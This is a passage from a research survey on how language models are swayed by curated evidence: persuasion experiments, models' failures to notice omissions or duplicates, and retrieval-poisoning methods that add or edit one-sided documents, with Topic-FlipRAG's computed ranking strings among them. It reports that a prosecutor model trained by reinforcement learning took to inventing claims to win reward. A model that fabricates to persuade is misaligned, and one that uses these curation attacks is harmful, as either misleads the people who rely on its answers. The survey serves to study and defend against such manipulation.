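A reader who sees the same documents but knows that there were ten studies, and that the manufacturer shows three positive ones whenever they exist, raises their estimate only to 55% and doesn't buy. For the 8% of drugs without three positive studies, the estimate drops to about 1%, and the average is again 50%.

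The manufacturer needs only one positive study, not three. One is enough to raise the naive hospital's confidence in the drug to 64%, above the 60% the hospital requires, and more than 99% of useless drugs have at least one positive study.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use this contrast as a diagnostic. In their model, a lobbyist who commissions research for a rational politician pays either for a study that reveals everything or for no study at all. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that the lobbyists may be unable to commit to leaving the results alone, or that real payoffs may differ from those in their simple model. More generally, they treat persuasion that systematically harms its audience as a sign of limited rationality.

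### Language models in both seats

Researchers have begun to play these games with language models as persuaders and readers. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, drew 475 test cases from four collections of human arguments. One model argued for a claim, and a second gave its stance on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven models took turns as the persuader against the same small reader, Llama-3.1-8B:

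| Persuader | Average gain, one message | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

These gains don't by themselves show that the reader is irrational. The prosecutor raises convictions from 0% to 60% without changing the judge's average belief, and a stance is closer to a verdict than to a probability. The differences between readers are harder to reconcile with the theory. When DeepSeek-R1 sent a single message, Llama-3.1-8B moved by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, by 1.48. Cheng and You acknowledge that such models are not the fully rational readers the theory assumes.

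The persuaders in this test also wrote their own arguments, so they could win through wording as well as through what they chose to reveal. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (Duetting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) defines framing as a message that may affect belief in a non-Bayesian way, and models it separately from the curator's choice of what to reveal. A curator who only picks other people's documents can't reword them, so the gains above probably overstate what selection alone would achieve with these readers.

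In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with one model as prosecutor and another as juror. The prosecutor was supposed to select from a fixed set of evidence on record. In one version, the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction and gave a new figure after each of three exchanges. The researchers trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earns reward, and rewarded it almost entirely for raising the juror's figure.

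Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the figure by an average of 0.49 over 100 test trials. After training, the average rise was 0.86, which put the average juror at 96%. If 10% had been a sound prior for these trials, a rational juror's average would have stayed at 10%. But the experimenters assigned that starting point, and many of the defendants may well have been guilty, so some of the rise could be legitimate.

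The gain from training can't be credited to better selection, because the prosecutor also went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. Several honest techniques, such as appeals to logic, were also associated with large shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from lies. Adding guidance on acceptable techniques, honest examples and penalties for dishonesty gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty. A developer who wants a model to persuade only by choosing among true documents apparently has to train it separately to be truthful.

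Commitment is difficult to reproduce in conversation, so He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried having their persuader tell the reader how honest it is instead. A car seller might say that when a car is bad, there is an 80% chance they will lie and recommend it. If half of all cars are good and the seller recommends every good one, a buyer who believes this should think a recommended car has a 56% chance of being good.

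But nothing forces the seller to follow those odds. A seller who recommends every car could state the same odds, and the recommendation would then be uninformative. A rational reader would want a reason to believe the stated odds, but the models were often persuaded without one. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as persuader and the key probabilities and payoffs supplied, messages that spelled out the calculation succeeded 98% of the time on average, compared with 58% for a simple appeal.

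He and colleagues also checked whether the reader followed the arithmetic. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles and a reader that knew the theory, correct calculations persuaded the reader 80% of the time, wrong ones 56%, and irrelevant ones in the same format 75%. The reader evidently noticed some errors, but most of the effect didn't depend on the numbers being relevant. Readers did respond to stakes, and tripling the loss from a bad outcome cut the success rate of the explicit calculations from 96% to 31%. Small models tended to accept any argument.

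*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with a rational reader. In it, six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, played the court in Old Bailey trials. The court read the evidence in three instalments, starting with the items either most or least favourable to conviction, and no model argued the case.

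GPT-5, told to update by Bayes' rule, convicted after the first instalment in 87.0% of trials when the prosecution's best evidence came first and in 21.9% when it came last. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the figures were 55.5% and 11.6%. The gap shows how far a curator could move these models by choosing which third of a file to show them and withholding the rest. It isn't an error in updating, because the models had seen different evidence by that point.

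Once a court has read all the evidence, the order in which it was presented shouldn't affect the verdict. Cheng and colleagues found that order affected all the models, which convicted more often when the prosecution's evidence came first. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule didn't eliminate the effect. The researchers also compared the models' stated probabilities with calculated ones on trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The correlation was moderate for the larger models and weaker for the smaller ones.

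Training on several mathematical rules for updating beliefs, including biased ones, helped the small models. Llama-3.1-8B's average error on unfamiliar versions of those rules fell from 0.237 to 0.175. But even the Bayesian calculation in these tests doesn't account for how the evidence was chosen, so a model that matched it perfectly would still give the useless drug an 84% chance of working after reading three positive studies.

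## How models weigh many documents and whether they notice gaps

The drug calculation multiplies the odds once for each study, so the order of the studies makes no difference and a second copy of a study adds nothing. Language models do not follow this rule when they answer from many documents. Experiments have begun to show what influences their answers, and a curator can control much of it without stating anything false.

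### Ten copies of one document

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset built from 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Web searches for both answers produced 15,058 documents, about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no. Each document is a single paragraph from a web page, without its source or date.

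Naphade had four models answer questions from memory and then again after reading documents. When the documents covered both sides, the models changed their answers on 10% to 22% of the questions. On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade then showed them only documents that opposed their first answer, up to ten at a time, and they changed it 63% to 68% of the time. A curator could therefore change many more of a model's answers by keeping one side out of the context window.

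The models gave way even more often when all the opposing documents were rewordings of a single one:

| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |

A correct reasoner would count the rewordings once, just as ten write-ups of one drug study are still one study.

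GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and they may simply have been clearer than the web paragraphs, three quarters of which the labelling models had rated as weak evidence. But for Llama-3.1-70B, different documents worked better than rewordings when there were only one or two. The rewordings overtook them as the number grew, which suggests that the repetition itself caused the rewordings' advantage.

Repetition had less effect when the context already held one document for each side. In that case, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to different documents than to rewordings, but smaller models sometimes still did the opposite. The models noticed a conflict between documents at least about 90% of the time. They were worst at identifying which side each document took when nearly all the documents took the same side, which is the kind of set a curator would assemble.

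The order of the documents mattered less. With one document for each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting it came first.

The documents changed the answers of larger models less than those of smaller ones. Naphade fitted a curve to ten models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The curve puts the shift in the probability of a "yes" at about 18 percentage points for the smallest model and 12 for the largest, though size explained only about half of the variation. This stability offers little protection, because a model whose first answer is hard to change will also resist good evidence.

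An auditor also can't reliably learn what swayed the model by asking it. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one whose absence changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer most. The model named that document in only 26% of cases, while guessing would have been right in roughly 11%.

### A long record against a good one

Unlike a reworded document, a longer record adds information, but models may give it too much weight. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) had nine models read statements about two communities of animals and choose a teammate from one of them. The statements described 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones by the larger community, and 9 good and 4 bad by the smaller. The proportions are the same, but on average the models chose the smaller community only 15% of the time, compared with 46% for people.

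Choosing the larger community isn't clearly a mistake. Suppose a reader initially treats every rate of good deeds as equally likely. After reading the statements, this reader should estimate the rate at 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller, because a good record in a small sample is more likely to be luck.

The models' choices were harder to justify in a follow-up test. Mai and colleagues gave the larger community a slightly worse record, with 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and left the smaller at 9 and 4. The same calculation now favours the smaller community, by 66.7% to 65.4%, but GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the time and GPT-4o 22%. When the choice was which of two companies to invest in, they chose the smaller company with the better record 41% and 35% of the time.

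The difference in quality was at most three percentage points, so a wrong choice would matter little. We also can't tell from the test how large a difference the extra volume would outweigh. When both communities had 13 statements, but good deeds made up 54% of one record and 69% of the other, GPT-5.2 chose the better community 71% of the time. So it can use rates, at least when the records are equally long. If a firm has a long, ordinary record and its rival has a short, slightly better one, the firm might therefore gain by publishing its whole record, including bad reports.

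### Knowing which source is better

A careful reader also considers how reliable each source has been and whether two reports come from the same observation. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in *What Counts as Evidence?*. In one test, two sources disagree. One was right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four of eight. The model has to say which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim it supports. The researchers then swap the two records and change nothing else.

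If the reader takes the records at face value and has nothing else to go on, the better source's claim is seven times as likely to be true as the other one. The model's choice should therefore change when the records do. These are the results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
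|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All six models could tell which source was more reliable, but in some of them reliability had almost no influence on the decision. Other models responded strongly to features that should not matter. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by less than 1 point when the researchers swapped the records, but by 44 points when they changed the order in which the text presented the events.

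Whether reports shared an origin had a larger effect on some of these models. When two speakers agreed, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 75 points depending on whether the speakers were passing on one observation or two separate ones. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 59 points, though they hardly changed when a report appeared twice (2 points) or when a second speaker passed on the same observation (6 points). GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points in this comparison but by less than 1 point when the evidence was arranged differently, so a model that discounts copies in one setting may not do so in another.

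These results look more encouraging than GroupQA's, but the scenarios include the source of each report, while GroupQA's rewordings had no such label. Models may be able to discount copies when told which reports are copies. A trade association that publishes ten accounts of one study has no reason to disclose that they all come from the same study.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use information they already had. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Organising those facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. The operator of a retrieval system could easily add such a rule, but it would help only if the system also had reliable information about each source's record.

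### Both sides on the list, one side in the verdict

With the ten drug studies, a curator could show two unfavourable results and still leave the reader at 80%. Showing contrary evidence may weaken the curator's influence even less when a model reads that evidence and then judges as if it weren't there. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured how often models do this when they have a better option.

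Xu had models fact-check claims and label each one "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence", or "not enough evidence". A cherry-pick override occurs when a model returns "supported" or "refuted" for a claim that the dataset labels "conflicting evidence". The models received all the evidence human annotators had collected for each claim, so a failed search can't explain these overrides.

One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models voted "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

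Xu tested four newer models individually on 150 conflicting claims:

| Model | One-sided verdicts, detailed instructions | One-sided verdicts, brief instructions | One-sided verdicts despite opposing evidence on the model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 13 of 37 |

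The detailed instructions explained when to call evidence conflicting, told the models not to force such cases into one side, and gave three worked examples. The brief instructions only named the four verdicts, with a few words on each. Most people who set up a fact-checking system would probably write instructions somewhere in between. On a second dataset, which artificially joins supporting and refuting sentences, the rates with detailed instructions were 24% to 38%.

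For the last column, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, and could see that list when it gave its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. The models typically overrode two such items, so a single stray remark doesn't explain the pattern.

Making the list first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29% to 18%, but the share of truly one-sided claims it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. Mistral Small 4's low rate in the table has a similar drawback, because the model was the least accurate of the four on one-sided claims.

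Some of these verdicts may be right. It is normal to list a weak objection and then rule against it, and many people would accept "refuted" for the claim about masks. Two human reviewers independently labelled 20 of the claims. One judged three to be conflicting and the other judged two, with no overlap. Xu therefore presents the rates as disagreement with the dataset's labels, not as confirmed errors. Xu also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, and longer reasoning might change the results.

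Switching to the brief instructions roughly doubled the share of one-sided verdicts for two of the models and nearly tripled it for Mistral Small 4, even though the evidence and labels stayed the same. A model with only brief instructions will often ignore a few unfavourable documents that a curator includes for appearances, but the curator can't be sure that it will.

Models can also fail to use evidence because the text makes something else more prominent. In *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) had models pick out the key sentences in mystery stories and name the people involved. In 25 of 37 runs on one story, the models chose a sentence that cast suspicion on a character, but they never chose the exonerating sentence next to it. In 31 of the runs, they named the same wrong set of people. The pilot used two stories written to mislead, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary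 documents.

### Noticing a hole

All of this evidence was in the context window. To cope with missing evidence, a reader needs to be able to notice that something is missing and to infer from a motivated party's silence that the missing part is unfavourable, as the sceptical buyer does in the theory of unraveling. A proofreader comparing two versions of a contract needs only the first ability, while the hospital reading a manufacturer's file needs both.

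*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the first ability in about its simplest form. It gave 14 models a complete text and a copy that lacked about a tenth of the lines, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The F1 score reaches 100 only if the model lists every missing line and nothing else.

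| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Models were far better at spotting additions than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, three models scored about 99.5, but the same three scored between 30 and 74 when lines were deleted. Scores also tended to fall when fewer lines were missing.

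Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models look up relevant parts of the text in front of them. Unlike an insertion, a deletion leaves no text for attention to find. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line" in angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

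That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker also shows the model exactly where to look, which would help whatever mechanism the model used. Models still sometimes failed to copy out the missing line even when a marker showed where the gap was.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve the task, and an agent that can run code could write one. But the program needs the complete version for comparison, which a curator doesn't supply. The researchers also warn that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model can handle omissions in realistic settings.

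Without a complete version, a reader can still ask whether the documents are enough to answer the question. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) compared ways of getting models to judge this on 11 sets of questions, many of which lacked a passage needed for the answer. When simply asked whether the information was sufficient, GPT-4o was right 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the set.

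Jain and Garimella's method asks a small model five times what information is missing, takes the most typical answer, and has GPT-4o check whether that information really is absent. This raised accuracy from 59% to 72% on one hard set of multi-step questions. Asking several times matters because the small model often contradicted itself. For example, according to one passage, Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour. Asked whether this was enough to tell what the band had earned from the tour, the model answered yes in one run and no in another.

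Whether documents answer a question can depend on whether reasonable inferences count, and either standard is defensible. Jain and Garimella's method at first accepted such inferences and scored 58% on a dataset that required the answer to be stated outright. It scored 90% after they told the checking model to accept only explicit statements.

Even when a model recognises that evidence can be insufficient, it may still give a verdict. In Xu's test, the four newer models returned "supported" or "refuted" for 9% to 29% of the claims labelled "not enough evidence", despite the detailed instructions. There were only 35 such claims, so these figures are imprecise.

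A more basic problem is that a curated file can easily pass a sufficiency test. Five positive studies contain plenty of information about whether a drug works and leave no obvious gap. A reader has to ask whether someone would have shown the studies if the results had been different, which a sufficiency test doesn't check.

### Inferring what silence means

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closest to measuring how models interpret omitted facts. In its game, MixTalk, one model plays the curator and another the reader. The curator knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each rated from 0 to 4. It decides which facts to state and may lie about them. The reader then estimates the ratings of all the facts, including those the curator left out.

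Half the facts are impossible to check. The reader can check some of the others, with a limit of two to four checks in the small games and three to eight in the large ones, and each check carries a penalty. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the curator loses its reward for that round. Both players know these rules, both players' goals and how the facts tend to vary.

For every omitted fact, Mahmud and colleagues compare the reader's estimate with the average value that both players knew in advance. They weight the differences by importance and add them up to get a "pessimism" score. A positive score means the reader assumed omitted facts were worse than average. The score is zero for a reader who fills every gap with the average, like the people who guessed 3 after silence on a scale from 1 to 5.

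In the small games, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. These scores are low partly because some curators left out very little and the score counts only omitted facts. In the large games, every curator left out at least half of what mattered to it, so readers had much more to be suspicious about. Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini still scored between −0.02 and 0.

Being good at choosing what to reveal didn't make a model a better reader. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best curators but earned less as a reader than every other model except GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two best readers and the weakest curator. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who had played both roles.

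A score near zero doesn't prove that a reader is naive. The curator pays for every fact it states, so it may leave some out to save money. It also wants the reader to get some facts right, and its silence about those isn't necessarily bad news. In the score, undue optimism about one fact can cancel out pessimism about another. Mahmud and colleagues also don't calculate how pessimistic a perfect reasoner would have been.

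A direct test would avoid these complications by having a model play the reader in Jin and colleagues' number game, where the curator saves nothing by staying silent and always wants a high guess. The model's guesses after silence would show how sceptical it was, and they could be compared with those of the human players.

One variation of MixTalk partly matches this situation. Mahmud and colleagues let the reader, GPT-5-mini, see the true value of every fact that the curator, Grok 4.1 Fast, chose to disclose. This made lying largely pointless, so the curator instead disclosed only the facts that helped its case. In another variation, the curator could make statements freely and the reader could check none of them, so the curator lied and exaggerated much more.

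The reader, GPT-5-mini, was more pessimistic about omitted facts when the curator could lie freely than when it could only tell the truth or stay silent. The theory of unraveling predicts the opposite. A curator that can't lie has a clear reason to leave out bad news, while one that can lie freely can invent a good value for any fact, so its silence reveals little. GPT-5-mini seems to have reacted to the curator's general trustworthiness rather than working out why it had left out a particular fact, though this result comes from a single pairing of two models.

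## One-sided but accurate articles added to a search collection

The curator in MixTalk could keep a fact from the reader by leaving it out. This often fails on the open web, because other people have already published it. A curator there can still add pages, and Wu and Saxena, at the National University of Singapore, measured how much influence this gives. In their technique, Epistemic Bias Injection, the curator adds passages that argue one side of a disputed question, so that they make up most of the few passages the retriever returns.

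### Scoring the side a text takes

Wu and Saxena needed a number for how far a text leans to one side. They start with eight passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints, and software turns each into a vector. Because the topic is the same throughout, the passages should differ mainly in stance. The direction in which the vectors vary most should therefore run from one side of the debate to the other. A text's *polarization score* is its position along that direction:

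$$u=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\ \text{Var}_j(v^{\top}e_j),\qquad PS(d)=u^{\top}E(d)$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_8$ are the vectors of the eight passages, $u$ is the direction of greatest variation, and $E(d)$ is the vector of the text $d$.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two passages in favour of stricter carbon rules have the vectors (4, 1) and (4, 2), and two passages against have (1, 1) and (1, 2). The first number varies more than the second, so the score is the first number. A new passage at (3, 2) scores 3, which is mildly in favour. The second number, which might reflect writing style, does not affect the score.

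The method needs no labels, so it can't determine which end of the scale means "for". It also assumes that stance is the main difference between the eight passages.

To check the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions, from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. The two automatic measures agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they put the passages in the same order. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the score on model-written articles whose side they knew. That version sorted 73% to 95% of the articles correctly, depending on the software that produced the vectors. Wu and Saxena use the most accurate software.

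They define bias as the change in an answer's score after the curator's additions:

$$B = PS(\text{answer after}) - PS(\text{answer before})$$

A bias of zero means that the answer didn't move, whichever side it took to begin with.

### Ten new passages for five places

The main test used 452 disputed questions and 4,662 documents, about ten per question, that Ziems and colleagues had collected. The documents are web pages from the top ten Google results for each question in October 2023, which makes the test more realistic. Wu and Saxena call them Wikipedia pages, but only the topics came from Wikipedia. Wu and Saxena added one, five or ten model-written passages arguing the same side, and the retriever returned five passages in total.

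Before the additions, 64% of the retrieved passages were relevant originals. Adding one passage cut that share by 15%, and adding ten cut it by as much as 98%. With a 98% cut, the model received roughly one relevant original passage for every sixteen questions.

About 87% of the added passages were one-sided and matched the question more closely than any original page. A passage written to answer a particular question tends to match it better than a page written for another purpose. Wu and Saxena also cite research suggesting that retrievers tend to favour text written by language models.

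Answers from Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1 all shifted with the retrieved passages by similar amounts, and shifted further when more articles were added. Even before the additions, the answers scored close to the average of the passages in the context window. The models were already taking their stance from the documents, so a curator could change their answers by changing the documents.

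A larger model may reason better about what it reads, but if all five passages argue for the same side, it has to supply the opposing case from its training. These three models also have different makers and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. In GroupQA, larger models shifted somewhat less.

In every run, the model had instructions to think critically about the passages and form its own conclusion. Critical reading helps most when a passage contains a falsehood or a bad argument, and a sound argument for one side may contain neither. The instructions also discouraged simply summarising the passages, which may have pushed the model towards taking a side. The instructions didn't prevent the shift, but because every run included them, we can't tell whether they reduced it.

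Wu and Saxena's method also has a weakness, because they used the polarization score both to choose the one-sided passages and to judge the answers. If a model borrows phrases from those passages, its answer's score could change even if its conclusion stays the same.

### Were the passages true?

Wu and Saxena say they designed their writing instructions to ensure accuracy, but the version in their appendix asks only for a persuasive article that matches an example's stance and strength. The claim that the passages are true therefore depends mostly on the automated fact-check mentioned earlier, which used WikiCheck. This tool searches Wikipedia for sentences related to a claim and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information (Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper, 2021).

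| | Passages for one side | Passages for the other side | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without enough information | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| Supported, as a share of checkable sentences | 73% | 79% | 63% |
| Supported, as a share of all sentences (approximate) | 23% | 25% | 18% |

The last row follows from the other two. WikiCheck confirmed only about a quarter of the sentences in the one-sided passages and contradicted another 7% or 8%. Many of the rest were definitions or made sense only in context, so WikiCheck's failure to confirm them isn't evidence that they were false.

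WikiCheck is also unreliable. It chose the right label 57.5% of the time on a standard benchmark, and Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper caution against relying on such systems completely. Although Wu and Saxena's result is good evidence that WikiCheck can't pick out the curator's passages, it does little to show that the passages are accurate.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, ran a more convincing check. They also used model-written documents, but based them on arguments from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. Two people compared 252 of the 588 documents with their sources. After reviewing doubtful cases and settling disagreements, they judged that the sources supported every verifiable claim and that every document was clearly one-sided. The check wouldn't catch errors in the sources themselves, but it rules out the simplest explanation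 for the effect, that the writing model had made things up.

### A smaller dose for newer models

Yang and colleagues asked 210 questions on 42 topics. The original ProCon documents were almost evenly split, 738 for and 740 against. The researchers added two to seven documents per topic, all supporting the same side. A separate model labelled each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1), so the score used to choose documents was not also used to judge answers.

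Without added documents, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.04. Seven supporting documents per topic raised the average to +0.37, and seven opposing ones lowered it to −0.33. A rise of 0.33 would result if a third of the answers went from neutral to supportive, or a sixth went from opposed to supportive. Even two documents per topic, about 6% of the ProCon material on it, moved the average to +0.12 when they were supporting and −0.13 when they were opposing.

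The curator achieved this without filling all five places. At the highest dose, an average of only 1.7 of the five retrieved documents were additions on the supporting side, or 1.4 on the opposing side. If the remaining documents are divided, one or two more on the same side can shift the model's judgment.

Four other models also moved in the curator's direction:

| Model | Average with supporting documents added | Average with opposing documents added | Gap |
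|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.50 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.37 | −0.42 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.44 | −0.35 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.37 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.32 | −0.10 | 0.41 |

The gap, which can be at most 2, shows how much the result depends on the curator's side. It is useful because each average also reflects the model's own leanings. Gemma-4-31B has the smallest gap, so its apparent resistance to opposing documents may not be due only to its more supportive starting point.

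Yang and colleagues also warned Claude Opus 4.8 that the documents might be unbalanced and told it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The averages moved closer to zero, but only from +0.37 to +0.26 and from −0.33 to −0.29. A warning can make a model more careful with the arguments it has, but it can't supply arguments that the documents leave out.

The setup favoured the curator in one respect, because the models had to answer in three to five sentences using only the documents and weren't allowed to call them insufficient. An assistant that can search again or express doubt might be harder to steer.

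### Questions with less room for argument

Wu and Saxena repeated their test on two collections with narrower questions. One, HotpotQA, consists of factual questions, some of which they had a model rewrite to be more open. For example, a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality became one about how their backgrounds shaped their films. The other asks for the next reply in a Reddit conversation. These are the results for the added passages, averaged over the two sides:

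| Collection | One-sided and closest to the question | Close to the question but not one-sided enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions | 87% | 2% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 22% |
| Reddit conversations | 47% | 33% |

The answers also shifted less in the narrower collections. If a question has only one reasonable answer, relevant passages tend to agree, and a writer can't say something very different without saying something false or changing the subject.

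Narrowness may not be the only reason for the Reddit result. The Reddit collection has many more original passages per question, so the ten added passages equaled only a fifth of the number of originals. HotpotQA is the fairer comparison because the additions there roughly matched the originals in number.

Wu and Saxena conclude that the technique works less well where there is a strong factual consensus. But one of their examples is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The model first describes an established safety record, then emphasises reports of fatigue and possible long-term effects after the articles are added. An article can accurately say that someone reported fatigue, even if large trials show that the vaccine is safe. A consensus limits the curator less when there are thousands of individual reports to choose from.

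### Editing documents that are already there

*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a curator who edits existing documents instead of adding new ones. The curator picks documents that already take the desired side and has a model revise them, changing at most a fifth of the text, so that they match more of the questions people ask about the topic. The curator then adds a short string of words that software has computed to raise the document's rank.

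Wu and Saxena argue that their curator needs less access, because publishing a page is easier than changing someone else's. This is clearly true of a private database, but the difference matters less for Wikipedia, which Gong and colleagues give as an example, since almost anyone can edit it.

Gong and colleagues rated answers from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive) and measured how far they moved in either direction. Answers moved by about 0.49 on average after the edits, but they varied by about 0.24 without any edits, so only the remaining 0.25 or so is attributable to the curator.

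The edits and the computed string work far better together than separately. In a further test with Llama-3.1, the attributable change was 0.37 with both, 0.10 with the edits alone and 0.12 with the string alone. An honest publisher might revise an article to cover more questions but would be unlikely to add a string of words chosen for a ranking system, so the figure for the edits alone is the better guide to what truthful editing can do. However, these tests used the five least relevant documents on the chosen side, which made the curator's job harder. Wu and Saxena's passages, by contrast, reached the top with ordinary prose.

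The effect may also be smaller on other models. *Confundo* (2026), which presents a different way of planting texts, reports that Topic-FlipRAG did not make Qwen3-8B's answers more negative. Without planted texts, only 6% of that model's answers were negative, and most were neutral. But this comparison measured emotional tone, so it could miss answers that oppose a policy in neutral language.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the change affected people's views. They had 54 students ask a system questions about two topics, three rounds for each, and then rate their own views from 0 to 1. Half of the students unknowingly used a version with edited documents. On whether people should become vegetarian, this group averaged 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the others. On whether humans should colonise space, where the edits favoured the case against, it averaged 0.59, compared with 0.76. Each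 group had only 27 students, and the comparison uses ratings from after the session, so the groups may have differed somewhat from the start.

### Biased compared with what?

Wu and Saxena argue that their before-and-after comparison can show whether a curator has biased the model without defining a neutral position. This matters because people who disagree about carbon regulation will also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. They describe the threat as "the covert, unauthorized redistribution of retrieved stances".

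This reply works for measurement, but it doesn't settle whether a shift is harmful. Suppose a collection consists mostly of a manufacturer's pages about its drug, and a health agency adds ten accurate articles about the risks. By Wu and Saxena's definition, the agency has introduced bias, just as the manufacturer would have if it had added its pages after the agency's articles. The words "covert" and "unauthorized" might separate the two cases, but the score measures neither. Nobody needs permission to publish on the open web, and a trade association that signs its articles isn't acting covertly, even if the model's answer never names it.

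The ten drug studies don't raise this problem. The full record supports a 34% chance that the drug works, so a reader who estimates 94% is 60 percentage points too high. For a question about what a country should do, a shift in the score shows that the curator had influence, but we need a separate argument to show that the new answer is worse.

Yang and colleagues instead measure the distance from zero, where supportive and opposed answers cancel out. That gives them a fixed target, but nothing guarantees that the evidence supports "yes" on exactly half of their questions. (Claude Opus 4.8 happened to start at +0.04, so for that model the two baselines nearly coincide.)

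Ziems and colleagues warn that giving every side equal exposure can amplify misinformation. They also point out that a search system can't always avoid swaying readers by choosing neutral documents. An undecided voter who reads neutral, factual biographies of two candidates might still be swayed by which one the search engine lists first.

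## True fragments arranged into a false story

A one-sided answer about carbon rules is hard to prove wrong. Rumours about news events are easier to judge, because most of them concern plain matters of fact. A team at the University of Liverpool tested whether a curator could get language models to accept such rumours using only true posts. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) presented the method, and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) added controls and a possible defence.

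### The first victim

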